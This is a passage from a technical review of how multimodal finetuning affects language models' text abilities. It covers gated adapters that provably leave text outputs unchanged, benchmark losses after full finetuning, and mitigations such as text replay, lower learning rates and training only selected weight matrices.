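The proof depends on the gate being closed at the right times. Audio is easy to recognise because it arrives as separate vectors. Tonmoy and colleagues also added thermal images, which are harder to recognise. They copy each image's single channel into three and pass it through the model's ordinary image encoder in the same format as a colour photograph, so the calling program must declare that the image is thermal. Tonmoy and colleagues contrast their gate with older methods that need a task label, but for thermal images this declaration serves much the same purpose.

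They checked the implementation by requiring a difference of exactly zero:

- After every training run, no original parameter had changed.
- In the released audio model, text and image outputs were the same with the adapters attached as with them removed.
- With the audio and thermal packs both loaded, text, image and video outputs matched the original model's. Audio outputs matched those of a model with only the audio pack, and thermal outputs those of a model with only the thermal pack.

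They also ran comparisons in which the outputs should differ. With its gate open, the thermal pack changed the output by up to 0.10, so the text outputs did not match only because the adapters did nothing. Such tests cover only the inputs tried, and the proof covers the rest, but the tests can catch code that violates the proof's assumptions.

The adapters also improved audio search. In the main experiment, Tonmoy and colleagues trained models with and without adapters on the same 45,000 captioned sounds. They measured R@10, the share of searches in which the right item appears among the top ten results. When searching for a sound's caption, R@10 rose 3.4 points, from 63.1 to 66.5 percent. Two repetitions with different random seeds gave gains of 4.6 and 5.4 points. They had set a threshold of 3 points in advance and regard single differences below about 2 points as noise.

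The position of the new parameters seems to matter more than their number. Rank-128 adapters added 14.8 million parameters and gained 2.5 points, whereas adding 11.8 million to the connector in the team's earlier work brought no improvement. This supports adding capacity inside the layers. But the team did not train adapters without a gate, so the experiment does not show whether exact preservation reduces audio performance. An ungated version could also adapt its text vectors to the sounds, and might score higher.

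The thermal pack had a larger effect. Tonmoy and colleagues trained it on 61,320 thermal images with captions. In thermal image-to-caption search, R@10 rose from 0.224 to between 0.777 and 0.785 across three seeds. The unmodified model started lower here because it processed thermal images as ordinary pictures.

### The limits of exact preservation

Proposition 1 does not cover inputs that contain the new modality. If a prompt combines a recording with a written question, the adapters process the question's words too. Tonmoy and colleagues reason that the original model had no audio or thermal interface, so there was no earlier behaviour to lose. That is true of audio but less so of thermal images, because the original model could already detect people in them with 95.4 percent accuracy. With the released pack active, accuracy was between 91.8 and 94.3 percent. A user who needs the old result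 can still submit the thermal image as an ordinary image. The team did not test inputs that would open two gates at once.

Exact equality also requires running both models with the same numerical precision, the same low-level routines and the same grouping of requests into batches. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A different chip or batch size can reorder additions. The original model would vary for the same reason, so the extended model is just as repeatable.

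All the experiments use one 2-billion-parameter model. The proof doesn't depend on the model's size or on its output being an embedding, so it should also apply to a model that generates text. Each new implementation would still need its own tests, because a gate left open by mistake would silently alter the text path. To prevent this during training, the code stops with an error if it receives text while the audio gate is open.

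### Equal averages, different answers

Full finetuning changes θ, which rules out any proof of this kind. A developer can only test the finetuned model and compare its scores with the original's, and those scores are usually averages.

Suppose the original model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After finetuning, 50 of those answers are wrong, and 50 answers that used to be wrong are right. The score is 70 percent both times, although 100 results differ. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, as

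Δ = 100 (G − L) / N

where G is the number of answers gained, L the number lost and N the number of questions. Only the difference between G and L affects the score. With 700 right answers both times, L could be anything from 0 to 300, so an unchanged score is compatible with as many as 600 changed results.

Researchers call a change from right to wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all questions, which is 5 percent in the example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by only the number of questions that the old model answered correctly, which gives 50 out of 700, or 7.1 percent.

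Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they found:

| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Right before | Of these, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 826 | 234 (28.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
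| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 999 | 274 (27.4%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (24.7%) |

Llama 3.1 scored only 0.6 points lower than Llama 3, yet it missed more than a quarter of the questions that Llama 3 had got right. It must have gained about 260 correct answers on other questions. Even Gemma 2, which scored far higher than its predecessor, missed 217 questions that the predecessor had got right. *MUSCLE* (2024) also reports such errors, called negative flips, within model families, with more of them when the new version was only slightly better than the old one.

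These updates changed text models without adding images, so they show how much an average can hide, but not how many answers multimodal finetuning would change. MMLU-Pro is also an extreme case, because models of this size get most of its questions wrong and many of their right answers are uncertain. Sheng and Lu found that flips on multiple-choice questions were concentrated among the old model's low-confidence answers. On GSM8K, whose arithmetic problems are easier, the models lost 2.6 to 23.6 percent of their right answers.

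Some lost answers were only lucky guesses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options, and that guesses before and after training are independent. If a is the accuracy before training and b the accuracy after, the expected share of flips from right to wrong through guessing alone is

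(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

In the example with 1,000 questions, if each question has four options, the formula gives 0.3 / 3 × 0.3 = 0.03. Guessing would then account for 30 of the 50 lost answers, leaving 20 as evidence of lost knowledge. For the Llama update, assuming ten options per question, guessing would account for about 157 of the 277 losses, leaving about 120. These figures are rough because the assumption of independence is doubtful for two versions of the same model.

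The correction helps estimate lost knowledge, but it can't verify that behaviour is unchanged, because a different guess is still a different output. A lost answer also doesn't always mean that the knowledge is lost. Harmon and colleagues found that a model trained further on code might answer a factual question and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract.

An average over many benchmarks can also hide a loss in one area. *CapTrack* (2026) found that models with almost no average change after further training often became substantially worse in some respects, notably robustness, behavioural preferences and consistency across conversation turns. Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved.

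### How to check a preservation claim

For a model with a frozen backbone, a developer can check exact preservation directly:

1. Compare every original weight with the released version, and list any additions, such as new entries in the embedding table, separately.
2. Read the code to confirm that the new modules do not run on text-only inputs, or that it cancels every update they make.
3. Run the same text-only prompts with the new modules attached and with them removed, under the same settings. Every next-token probability should match exactly. Probabilities are a better test than generated text, because chat models usually choose among likely tokens at random.
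4. Run prompts that contain an image. The outputs should change, or else the modules may not have been active in the test at all.
5. Put a text-only request in the same batch as a request with an image, and repeat the comparison with the modules removed but the batch otherwise the same. This tests the masking as well as the skipping.

For a finetuned model, the nearest equivalent is to compare its answers with the original model's, question by question, and to report gains and losses separately for each subject. The comparison also needs a second run of the original model. Harmon and colleagues sampled the model's words partly at random, so even an unchanged model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. The number of answers that flip between the two runs of the original shows how many would flip without finetuning.

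## How much language ability does full finetuning lose?

Three large open vision-language models from 2024 scored six to seven percentage points lower on text benchmarks than the language models they started from. Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *NVLM*, made the comparison while developing their own models at NVIDIA. They used MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. The changes, in percentage points, were:

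| Model | Backbone | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-1.5 40B | Nous-Hermes-2-Yi-34B | −2.2 | −11.1 | −5.0 | −9.2 | −6.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | −1.7 | −1.2 | −10.5 | −11.6 | −6.3 |
| InternVL-2-Llama3-76B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | −3.5 | −5.9 | −8.5 | −10.4 | −6.7 |

The average for InternVL-2 is the published one, although its four individual losses average 7.1.

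Across the three models, average scores fell by 2.5 points on MMLU, 8.0 on MATH and 10.4 on HumanEval. VILA's five-point loss on MATH was more than a fifth of its backbone's score of 21.8. Ten points on HumanEval is about 16 problems, so each model's figure is rough, but all three dropped by a similar amount.

Mathematics and programming may suffer most because they take many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If a model gets each of ten steps right 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent, it solves about 90 percent of problems. At 95 percent per step, it solves about 60 percent. Recalling a fact takes fewer steps, so the same drop in accuracy per step does less harm.

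The finetuning data for LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL included text-only examples, but these did not prevent the losses. Dai and colleagues blame the quality of the examples. They trained their own models on better ones, and those models' average score across the four tests rose.

Dai and colleagues also list two frozen models, Llama 3-V 70B and 405B, with a loss of exactly zero. Meta had not yet released the weights, so they deduced this from the design and entered the backbones' own scores. The deduction is sound only if the software skips the added layers when there is no image.

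### Do larger models lose less?

*PaLM-E* (2023) describes a family of models that take images and robot sensor readings as input vectors and produce text, including plans for a robot. It compares finetuned models of three sizes with the original PaLM language models on 21 text benchmarks, with one worked example in each prompt. Seventeen benchmarks test language understanding, mostly with multiple-choice questions. The other four require the model to generate an answer.

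| Backbone | Understanding, before and after | Relative change | Generation, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 64.7, 55.0 | −15.0% | 32.4, 4.1 | −87.3% |
| 62 billion | 72.3, 69.2 | −4.3% | 47.8, 18.4 | −61.6% |
| 540 billion | 78.2, 78.5 | +0.4% | 53.8, 51.7 | −3.8% |

On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the smallest model's score fell from 57.8 to 1.4 percent, while the largest model's rose slightly. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, even the largest model's score fell, from 81.4 to 74.6.

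The understanding scores understate the damage because a model can earn points by guessing. On HellaSwag, a model picks which of four endings fits a passage, so guessing scores 25 percent. The smallest model fell from 68.2 to 48.4, losing 29 percent of its score but 46 percent of its margin over guessing.

Versions of PaLM-E with a frozen backbone perform the same as PaLM on text, according to the paper. This follows from the design, since images enter only as input vectors.

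The trend with size is strong, but it comes from one model family and one data mixture, and the two larger models also had a bigger vision encoder than the smallest. In later results, size did not give the same protection. The models Dai and colleagues tested had backbones of 34 to 72 billion parameters and still lost six or seven points.

*Deep Pre-Alignment for VLMs* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found even larger losses with Qwen3, a more recent family of language models. Yu and colleagues trained a standard LLaVA-style model on 558,000 captioned images and then on a million visual instructions. They averaged scores on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH; MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 4-billion-parameter backbone fell from 67.9 to 45.1, and the 32-billion one from 76.3 to 53.1. The larger model lost slightly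 more, but size was not the only difference, because they trained it with LoRA to save computation, and for three passes through the instruction data instead of two.

### The choice of backbone

How much language ability a model loses can depend more on the language model it starts from than on its visual instruction data. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues) compared three LLaVA models with their backbones on eight text tests. Two were built on Vicuna, an open chat model, and one on Mistral, which scored higher than Vicuna before any visual training. The Mistral version scored lower than its backbone on seven of the eight tests. The Vicuna versions matched or beat their backbone on most tests and performed alike, even though their visual instruction data differed.

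All three models got worse at GSM8K and better at CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. To find out why CommonsenseQA scores rose, Ratzlaff and colleagues examined 60 questions that a LLaVA model answered correctly and its backbone did not. For 60 percent of them, a picture could have conveyed the relevant knowledge, such as where cars travel at very high speeds. They suggest that the models learned such facts from images. But they did not count how many of the lost or unchanged answers also concerned visible things. Another possible explanation for the gains is that the models became better at answering multiple-choice questions.

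Multimodal training may also improve some related abilities. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which vision-language models outperformed their backbones on spatial problems described in text.

Ratzlaff and colleagues conclude that stronger language models lose more, but two backbones are weak evidence for this. In *Wings*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern when they trained Vicuna and the stronger Qwen1.5 on the same multimodal data with the same vision encoder. Vicuna's MMLU score fell only from 51.2 to 50.6, while Qwen's fell from 60.9 to 51.2. On RACE-High, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Vicuna lost 6 points and Qwen lost 13. Using a different vision encoder made little difference.

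The two models ended with nearly equal MMLU scores, perhaps because the new data moved both toward the same level, but their GSM8K scores remained far apart, at 23.1 and 51.4. A stronger backbone may lose more because it starts with more ability, especially when the new training examples are worse than the ones its original developers used.

### Losses in reasoning models

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) starts from a 12-billion-parameter language model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and reports the model's text scores after each stage of multimodal training. The first stage trained only the projector, so the text scores were still the backbone's. NVIDIA then unfroze everything and trained on about 112 billion tokens, roughly 40 billion of which were text-only reasoning data from the backbone's earlier training.

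| Test | Backbone | After the first stage of full finetuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.7 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 75.9 | 68.0 | 71.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 70.0 | 50.9 | 69.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 65.0 | 60.9 | 64.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) | 77.8 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 84.2 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| RULER (using very long inputs) | 77.9 | 8.8 | 72.1 |

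The programming score fell by 19 points even though more than a third of the training tokens were text. Adding more code examples to the same stage did not help, but a later code-only stage restored the score.

The RULER score probably collapsed because the first stage of full finetuning limited sequences to 16,384 tokens, and images probably had little to do with it. The score recovered when NVIDIA trained on text examples averaging 160,000 tokens. The final model still scored below its backbone on every text measure NVIDIA lists, often by less than a point, but by six points on IFEval.

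Reinforcement learning on images can add to the loss. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) reports that two such methods lowered text-only scores on GSM8K and MATH-500. In *LINGUDISTILL*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) found that further multimodal finetuning cut a small model's text-only average by 14 percent. Both studies started with vision-language models, so these losses came on top of any from the models' earlier training.

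### Overwritten weights

The most general explanation for forgetting is that finetuning moves weights that old abilities also use, and its loss contains no penalty for the damage. Let θ be the original weights, δ the change that finetuning makes to them, and L the loss on the kind of text the model originally learned. For small changes,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of L at θ and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply L curves in each direction. After long training on text, g is close to zero, so the last term dominates. It grows with the square of the change: doubling every weight change quadruples the damage. Text examples in the new data counteract this by pulling the weights back towards values that suit text. PaLM-E had very little of this protection, because plain text made up only 0.5 percent of its training mixture.

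Experiments with smaller updates partly support this explanation. In *Wings*, Zhang and colleagues found that a lower learning rate, which makes each step smaller, protected text ability but weakened performance on images. LoRA had a similar effect. Qwen1.5 originally scored 60.9 on MMLU. With the same encoder and data, it scored 59.7 after LoRA training and 50.8 after full finetuning. The LoRA version also did worse on all four image tests, so it may have kept more text ability partly because it learned less from the new training. LoRA also doesn't always prevent large losses, since Yu and colleagues' larger model lost 23 points with it.

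If the weight changes cause the loss, moving the weights part of the way back should reduce it. Ratzlaff and colleagues tried this on the Mistral version of LLaVA, using a technique called model merging. In the direction they describe, the calculation is

M = θᵥ + α · trim(θ − θᵥ)

where θᵥ stands for the language-model weights after visual training and M for the merged weights. The trim operation keeps only the largest differences and sets the rest to zero. With α at 0.1, a weight that training had moved from 0.50 to 0.60 returns to 0.59. This small step recovered most of the lost language performance and improved three of five image tests, with no further training. Larger values of α brought the text scores closer to Mistral's but hurt performance on images.

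A recovery this large is hard to reconcile with the formula for L. If the damage grows with the square of the change in the weights, moving every weight a tenth of the way back removes only 19 percent of the damage, because 0.9² is 0.81. Accuracy can change more abruptly than loss, which may explain part of the difference. Much of the decline may also have come from the model picking up a new way of answering without losing the underlying ability.

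### Short answers

Many image datasets pair each question with an answer of only a few words. A model trained on them can learn to answer immediately, and will then fail problems it needs to work out in writing. Lee and colleagues' projector suppressed step-by-step reasoning in frozen backbones, so this can happen even when no weight in the language model changes.

The pattern of losses fits this explanation. In Yu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, the MATH-500 score fell 48 points, from 84.8 to 36.4, while MMLU-Redux fell 11 points and GPQA Diamond fell 9. Nemotron's training data included many worked chains of reasoning, and its MATH-500 score fell by less than one point. The contrast is large, but the two projects differ in too many ways for it to be proof.

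Some scores are too low for lost knowledge to explain. Yu and colleagues also tested Cambrian-1-8B, an earlier open vision-language model, which scored 8.1 percent on MMLU-Redux and 0.0 on GPQA Diamond. Both tests offer four options, so a model that knew nothing could get about 25 percent by guessing. The scoring program most likely could not find a valid choice in many of Cambrian-1-8B's replies.

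The speed of the decline is another clue. When Yu and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on increasing amounts of visual instruction data, its text average changed as follows:

| Visual instructions | Text average |
|---|---|
| none | 40.2 |
| 10,000 | 30.8 |
| 250,000 | 24.2 |
| 1 million | 22.8 |

More than half of the total loss in language ability came from finetuning on the smallest dataset, which had 10,000 examples, one percent as many as the largest. At the stated batch size and number of passes, that is about 80 weight updates. In so few updates, a model can probably change how it answers more easily than it can lose a large body of knowledge. The two may be equally bad for a user, but a change in answering style should be easier to reverse.

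### Attention to images

Zhang and colleagues' *Wings* paper links forgetting to the way attention changes around an image. Within a layer, they add up the attention that a group of positions S, such as all the words before the image, receives:

A(S) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ, with j limited to positions in S

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. Calculating A(S) for every layer gives a curve from the bottom of the network to the top. They compare the curve for the words before the image with the curve for the words after it:

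attention shift = 1 − ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the two curves, averaged over many prompts. If both rise and fall together, the shift is near 0. If one rises where the other falls, it approaches 2. Across more than 100 models that they trained, a larger shift went with a greater loss of text-only performance. They interpret this as a sign that the worse models concentrate too much on image vectors and neglect the text.

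However, Zhang and colleagues measured the attention shift on prompts that contain an image, while the loss they want to explain occurs on text-only prompts. Those prompts have no image vectors to draw attention away from the words, so competition for attention cannot be the direct cause. More aggressive training could increase both the attention shift and the forgetting, which would produce the same correlation.

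They also built a model to counteract the shift. It has small attention modules beside each layer's own attention, some for images and some for text, and a trained router that sets how much each contributes. It was trained on the same data as the ordinary Qwen version and scored 60.5 on MMLU, compared with that version's 51.2. The modules did little for arithmetic reasoning, since the GSM8K score rose only from 51.4 to 52.1, still well below the backbone's 56.8. The gains elsewhere do not prove the attention theory, because the recipe also updates the backbone in very small steps, which can protect text ability without any new modules.

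### How much of the loss is due to images?

Comparing a vision-language model with its backbone measures the combined effect of images and everything else in the training. The backbones in Dai and colleagues' comparison had already been instruction-tuned, and the developers of the vision-language models then trained them on different instruction data. If the new data was worse than the original, performance in mathematics and programming could have declined even without images.

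Full finetuning can also improve language ability. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a finetuning set in which a third of the examples are text only, followed by a stage that trains the language model on text from a stronger teacher. A model trained this way could beat its backbone on text benchmarks even if training on images did some harm.

A score also depends on the conversation template, the number of worked examples in the prompt, the space allowed for reasoning and the program that extracts the answer. Ratzlaff and colleagues handled this well by removing the vision parts and running the remaining language model through the same test program as the original. The same prompt may still suit one model better than the other, so it helps to test both with prompts that explicitly ask for a worked solution. If the finetuned model's score recovers, at least part of the loss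 came from a change in how it answers by default.

Random variation between training runs limits how small a loss these tests can detect. In *Staying VIGILant* (2026), MMLU and GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points across three training runs that differed only in random seed. By that standard, Qwen1.5's ten-point fall on MMLU is clearly real, while Vicuna's half-point fall could be chance.

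To isolate the effect of images, a researcher needs an additional model. Let A be the backbone's score and C its score after multimodal finetuning. B is the score of a copy of the backbone that receives the same training, with the same text, number of steps and learning rate, but without the image content. Then

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

The first bracket is the effect of further training on that text, and the second is the effect of the images. If the backbone scores 80, the image-free copy 75 and the multimodal model 73, images account for two of the seven points lost. The image-free copy is an imperfect control, because answering questions about missing images teaches a model to guess. A second control, trained on ordinary text instructions, would help show how much this guessing affects the scores.

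Two projects have made this comparison in pretraining. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares matched runs with and without visual content, and finds nearly the same average over 15 text benchmarks at every model size tested. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) compares a text-only model with one of the same size trained on the same text plus images, audio and video. On 13 text benchmarks, the multimodal model scored higher on seven, lower on five and the same on one, with an average gain of about 0.7 points. The multimodal models in both projects learned from images and text together from early on, so there was no finished language model to damage. Training on images evidently need not reduce language ability, so the losses more likely come from the timing and content of later finetuning.

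Among experiments on finished language models, Yu and colleagues' comes closest to isolating the effect of the images. They trained a second version of their 4-billion-parameter model on the same data, but first passed each image through a small vision-language model so that its features were closer to text when they reached the backbone. The text average then fell by 15.3 points instead of 22.8, so about a third of the loss depended on the form in which images reached the language model. Because the experiment had no image-free run, the remaining two thirds could come from the images, the accompanying text or both.

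## Can the language model be trained on images and keep its language ability?

NVIDIA's three NVLM models suggest that a language model can be trained on images and keep its language ability. Dai and colleagues finetuned all the weights of Qwen2-72B-Instruct on images and text together, and all three models averaged higher on text tests than the original. LLaVA-OneVision 72B, which has the same backbone, lost 6.3 points, so the outcome depends heavily on how developers train the model.

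Developers can try to preserve the model's language ability by changing the training data, limiting which weights change and by how much, or penalising the model for departing from its original answers. They can also change the form in which images reach the backbone, or train on images and text together from early on.

### Mixing text into the training

Text replay adds a second term to the training loss. If a share r of the examples contains only text, the loss is

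L(θ) = (1 − r) · L_image(θ) + r · L_text(θ)

For a small change δ in the weights, the text term contributes r(g + Hδ) to the gradient, where g and H are again the gradient and curvature of the text loss at the original weights. If the text comes from the backbone's own training data, g is close to zero, so the term has almost no effect at first and pulls the weights back harder as they move away. If the text is new, g is usually not zero, and the term teaches the model something it did not know. Developers call both "replay", but only the pull back towards the original weights preserves old abilities.

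A very small share of text in the training mixture gives little protection to language ability, as a simple example with one weight and invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the image examples push the weight upwards with a constant slope of 1, and the text loss has a curvature of 10. The weight then settles at a distance δ = (1 − r) / (10r) from its original value, where r is the share of examples that are text. If a third of the examples are text, the weight moves by 0.2. If 0.5 percent are text, as in PaLM-E's training mixture, it moves by about 20.

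Dai and colleagues built their text set from public collections of conversations, mathematics problems and programming tasks. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to improve the answers, and removed any prompts that also appeared in the test sets. Of the three models, NVLM-D feeds image features into the input, NVLM-X uses gated cross-attention layers, and NVLM-H feeds a thumbnail of the whole image into the input and sends the detailed parts through cross-attention.

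| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct (backbone) | 82.3 | 91.1 | 59.7 | 86.0 | 79.8 |
| NVLM-D | 82.0 | 92.9 | 73.1 | 88.4 | 84.1 |
| NVLM-X | 81.4 | 91.8 | 70.6 | 85.2 | 82.3 |
| NVLM-H | 80.4 | 91.5 | 71.4 | 86.6 | 82.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 80.6 | 89.9 | 49.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |

Most of the improvement is on MATH, where the three models gained 10.9 to 13.4 points. On the other three tests, NVLM-D gained 1.3 points on average, while NVLM-X and NVLM-H each lost about 0.3. All three scored slightly lower than the backbone on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge.

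The new training data probably explains the rise on MATH. The text set included several large collections of mathematics problems, and the image set included more, some of them text problems converted to images. GPT-4o scored 76.6 on MATH, well above the backbone's 59.7, so training on its answers could improve the backbone. Dai and colleagues also attribute the rise to the text data and the image-based mathematics problems.

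The NVLM experiments did not include training the backbone on the same text without images, so the size of any harm from images is unknown. If such a run had scored 76 on MATH, for example, NVLM-D's 73.1 would reflect a loss of about three points from adding images, even though it is 13 points above the original model. The NVLM results show that a fully finetuned model can score higher than its backbone on average, but not that training on images left the original abilities intact.

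Dai and colleagues think poorer text examples explain the other models' losses. That is plausible, but this too is untested, because they did not try another project's text in their own recipe. The learning rate may matter too. NVLM-D, which did best on text, was finetuned at a peak learning rate of 0.000002, a fifth of the rate for NVLM-X and NVLM-H.

Replay can also fail to preserve an ability, as it did with programming in Nemotron Nano V2 VL until NVIDIA added a training stage that used only code. A developer who relies on replay has to test each ability separately and adjust the data mixture.

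### Taking smaller steps

A lower learning rate makes each weight update smaller. In *Fine-Tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested how much this protects a model that can already process images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model, to choose which of four options named the object in a photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They then tested it on MMMU and VMCBench, where both the images and the questions differ from those in training.

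| Part trained | Learning rate | ImageNet accuracy | Change on MMMU and VMCBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.00001 | 91.6 | −33.6 |
| Language model | 0.000001 | 91.4 | −1.5 |
| Language model, with LoRA | 0.0001 | 91.1 | −3.0 |
| Vision encoder | 0.000001 | 91.0 | +0.5 |
| Projector | 0.000001 | 86.9 | +0.1 |

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth removed nearly all the damage to language ability and lowered the ImageNet score by only 0.2 points. This fits the idea that damage grows with the square of the weight change. If every weight moves a tenth as far, the increase in loss should be a hundredth as large. The drop in language accuracy shrank by a factor of about 22 rather than 100, but accuracy need not change in proportion to loss.

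The target task may have made preserving language ability look easier than it usually is. The model already answered 80 percent of the ImageNet questions correctly before training, and both learning rates reached the same maximum accuracy. A task that requires larger changes to the model could force a choice between learning the task and preserving language ability. Zhang and colleagues found this trade-off in *Wings*, where the models still had to learn to use images.

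Finetuning at a lower learning rate also failed on one of Li and colleagues' tests, ImageWikiQA, which shows ImageNet photographs but asks for facts about the objects, such as an animal's habitat. Accuracy still fell from about 53 to 43 percent. To find out why, they replaced one of the wrong options with the name of the object in the picture. The original model still answered 42 percent of the questions correctly, but the finetuned model answered less than 6 percent correctly because it usually chose the name, having learned to name whatever an ImageNet photograph showed regardless of the question.

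Mixing in other data largely fixed this. When half of the training examples came from LLaVA-665K, a varied collection of instructions, accuracy on ImageWikiQA improved markedly and ImageNet accuracy stayed within about a point. Raising the share to 70 percent did not help further. Adding pictures of flowers with the same kind of naming question helped very little, so varied questions seem to matter more than varied pictures. This may also help explain why some kinds of text replay work better than others.

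These tests show that small steps can protect a vision-language model's existing skills with images. Because every test includes an image, they do not measure text-only ability.

### Choosing which weights to train

Another approach is to finetune only some of the matrices in each layer. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, taught a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision model five skills one after another: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in pictures and telling the time from a clock. They then measured how much the model's performance had changed on eight other image benchmarks.

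Their choice of matrices follows from the structure of a layer. Self-attention has four matrices, for queries, keys, values and output, which control how positions exchange information. The feed-forward network in this model has three:

FF(x) = W_down (φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W_gate and W_up detect patterns in the vector x. W_down turns the detected patterns into an update to the running vector, which the model later uses to predict the next word. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that changing W_down could bias the model towards the short answers in its new training data, whatever the question.

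| Part trained | Trainable weights | Gain on each new skill (points) | Change on the eight other tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attention and feed-forward matrices | 6.5 billion | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 5.7 billion | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| W_gate and W_up only | 3.8 billion | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Self-attention matrices | 0.8 billion | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Vision encoder | 0.4 billion | +9.6 | −10.8 |

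The table's results are averages over three orders of the five skills. Freezing W_down prevented most of the forgetting and barely reduced learning. The number of trainable weights does not explain the pattern, because training the vision encoder, which has the fewest in the table, still caused a loss of nearly 11 points.

Zhu and colleagues then looked for the bias directly. While training the model to count, they periodically asked it to caption 100 ordinary pictures and recorded how likely it was to produce a number at each word. One model wrote the caption "There are 2 photos in the photo". The likelihood of producing a number rose sharply when they trained the whole language model or all the feed-forward matrices, and stayed near its original level when they trained only self-attention. Across training steps and methods, checkpoints that were more likely to produce numbers did worse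 on the eight other tests, with a rank correlation of −0.84.

Some of the lost performance also came back without any of the old training data. With all weights trainable, learning to count lowered the model's average on the eight tests from 76 to 63 percent, and then training on medical questions raised it to 74. Much of the original ability must have survived the counting stage, hidden by a tendency to answer with numbers. A score taken immediately after narrow finetuning can therefore exaggerate how much a model has lost.

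The recovery did not last through the whole sequence. With every weight trainable, the model finished an average of 27.4 points below its starting level. Training all the language model's matrices lowered performance by an average of 2.8 points after one skill and 23.3 points after five.

Selective training also reduced forgetting in two other models, though the results were less even and some forgetting remained in LLaVA-NeXT. Training only self-attention lowered LLaVA-NeXT's scores by 7.7 points, while training the whole language model lowered them by 35.9. Qwen2.5-VL's scores rose by 0.6 points when only self-attention was trained and fell by 24.6 when the whole language model was trained.

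This evidence is only indirect for text-only ability, because all eight tests use images and all three models could already process images at the start. A habit of answering with numbers could plausibly spoil text answers too, since the same weights produce them, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

### The limits of LoRA

LoRA does not always prevent forgetting, although it has a reputation for doing so because it trains few parameters. The low rank of its update BA limits the number of directions in which a layer can change, but not how far the layer can move in each. Losses on text therefore vary, from about one point on MMLU in *Wings* to 23 points on the text average of Yu and colleagues' larger model.

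A sequence of LoRA runs can do far more damage than a single run. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues, 2026) studies Janus-Pro-7B, a model that answers questions about images and also generates them. It uses one backbone for both tasks, with separate output layers for text and images.

Language ability was measured with perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

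A single training run appeared to do little harm to the model's other abilities. Training on Welsh text, for example, reduced perplexity on unseen Welsh from 40.7 to 9.6 without worsening the model's scores on four tests of other abilities. Training the model to generate images in an anime style raised perplexity on English Wikipedia text only from 13.71 to 13.78.

Colasurdo and colleagues then trained the same A and B matrices in three consecutive stages. In one chain, the model was trained on Welsh, then the anime style, then medical text. The other chain swapped the Welsh and medical text. The table gives perplexity on English text, followed by the size of BA relative to the original weights.

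| Stage completed | Welsh first | Medical text first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| First text run | 12.2 (1.90%) | 11.9 (1.48%) |
| Image-generation run | 229.8 (2.76%) | 1,950 (2.39%) |
| Second text run | 12.1 (3.33%) | 12.4 (3.17%) |

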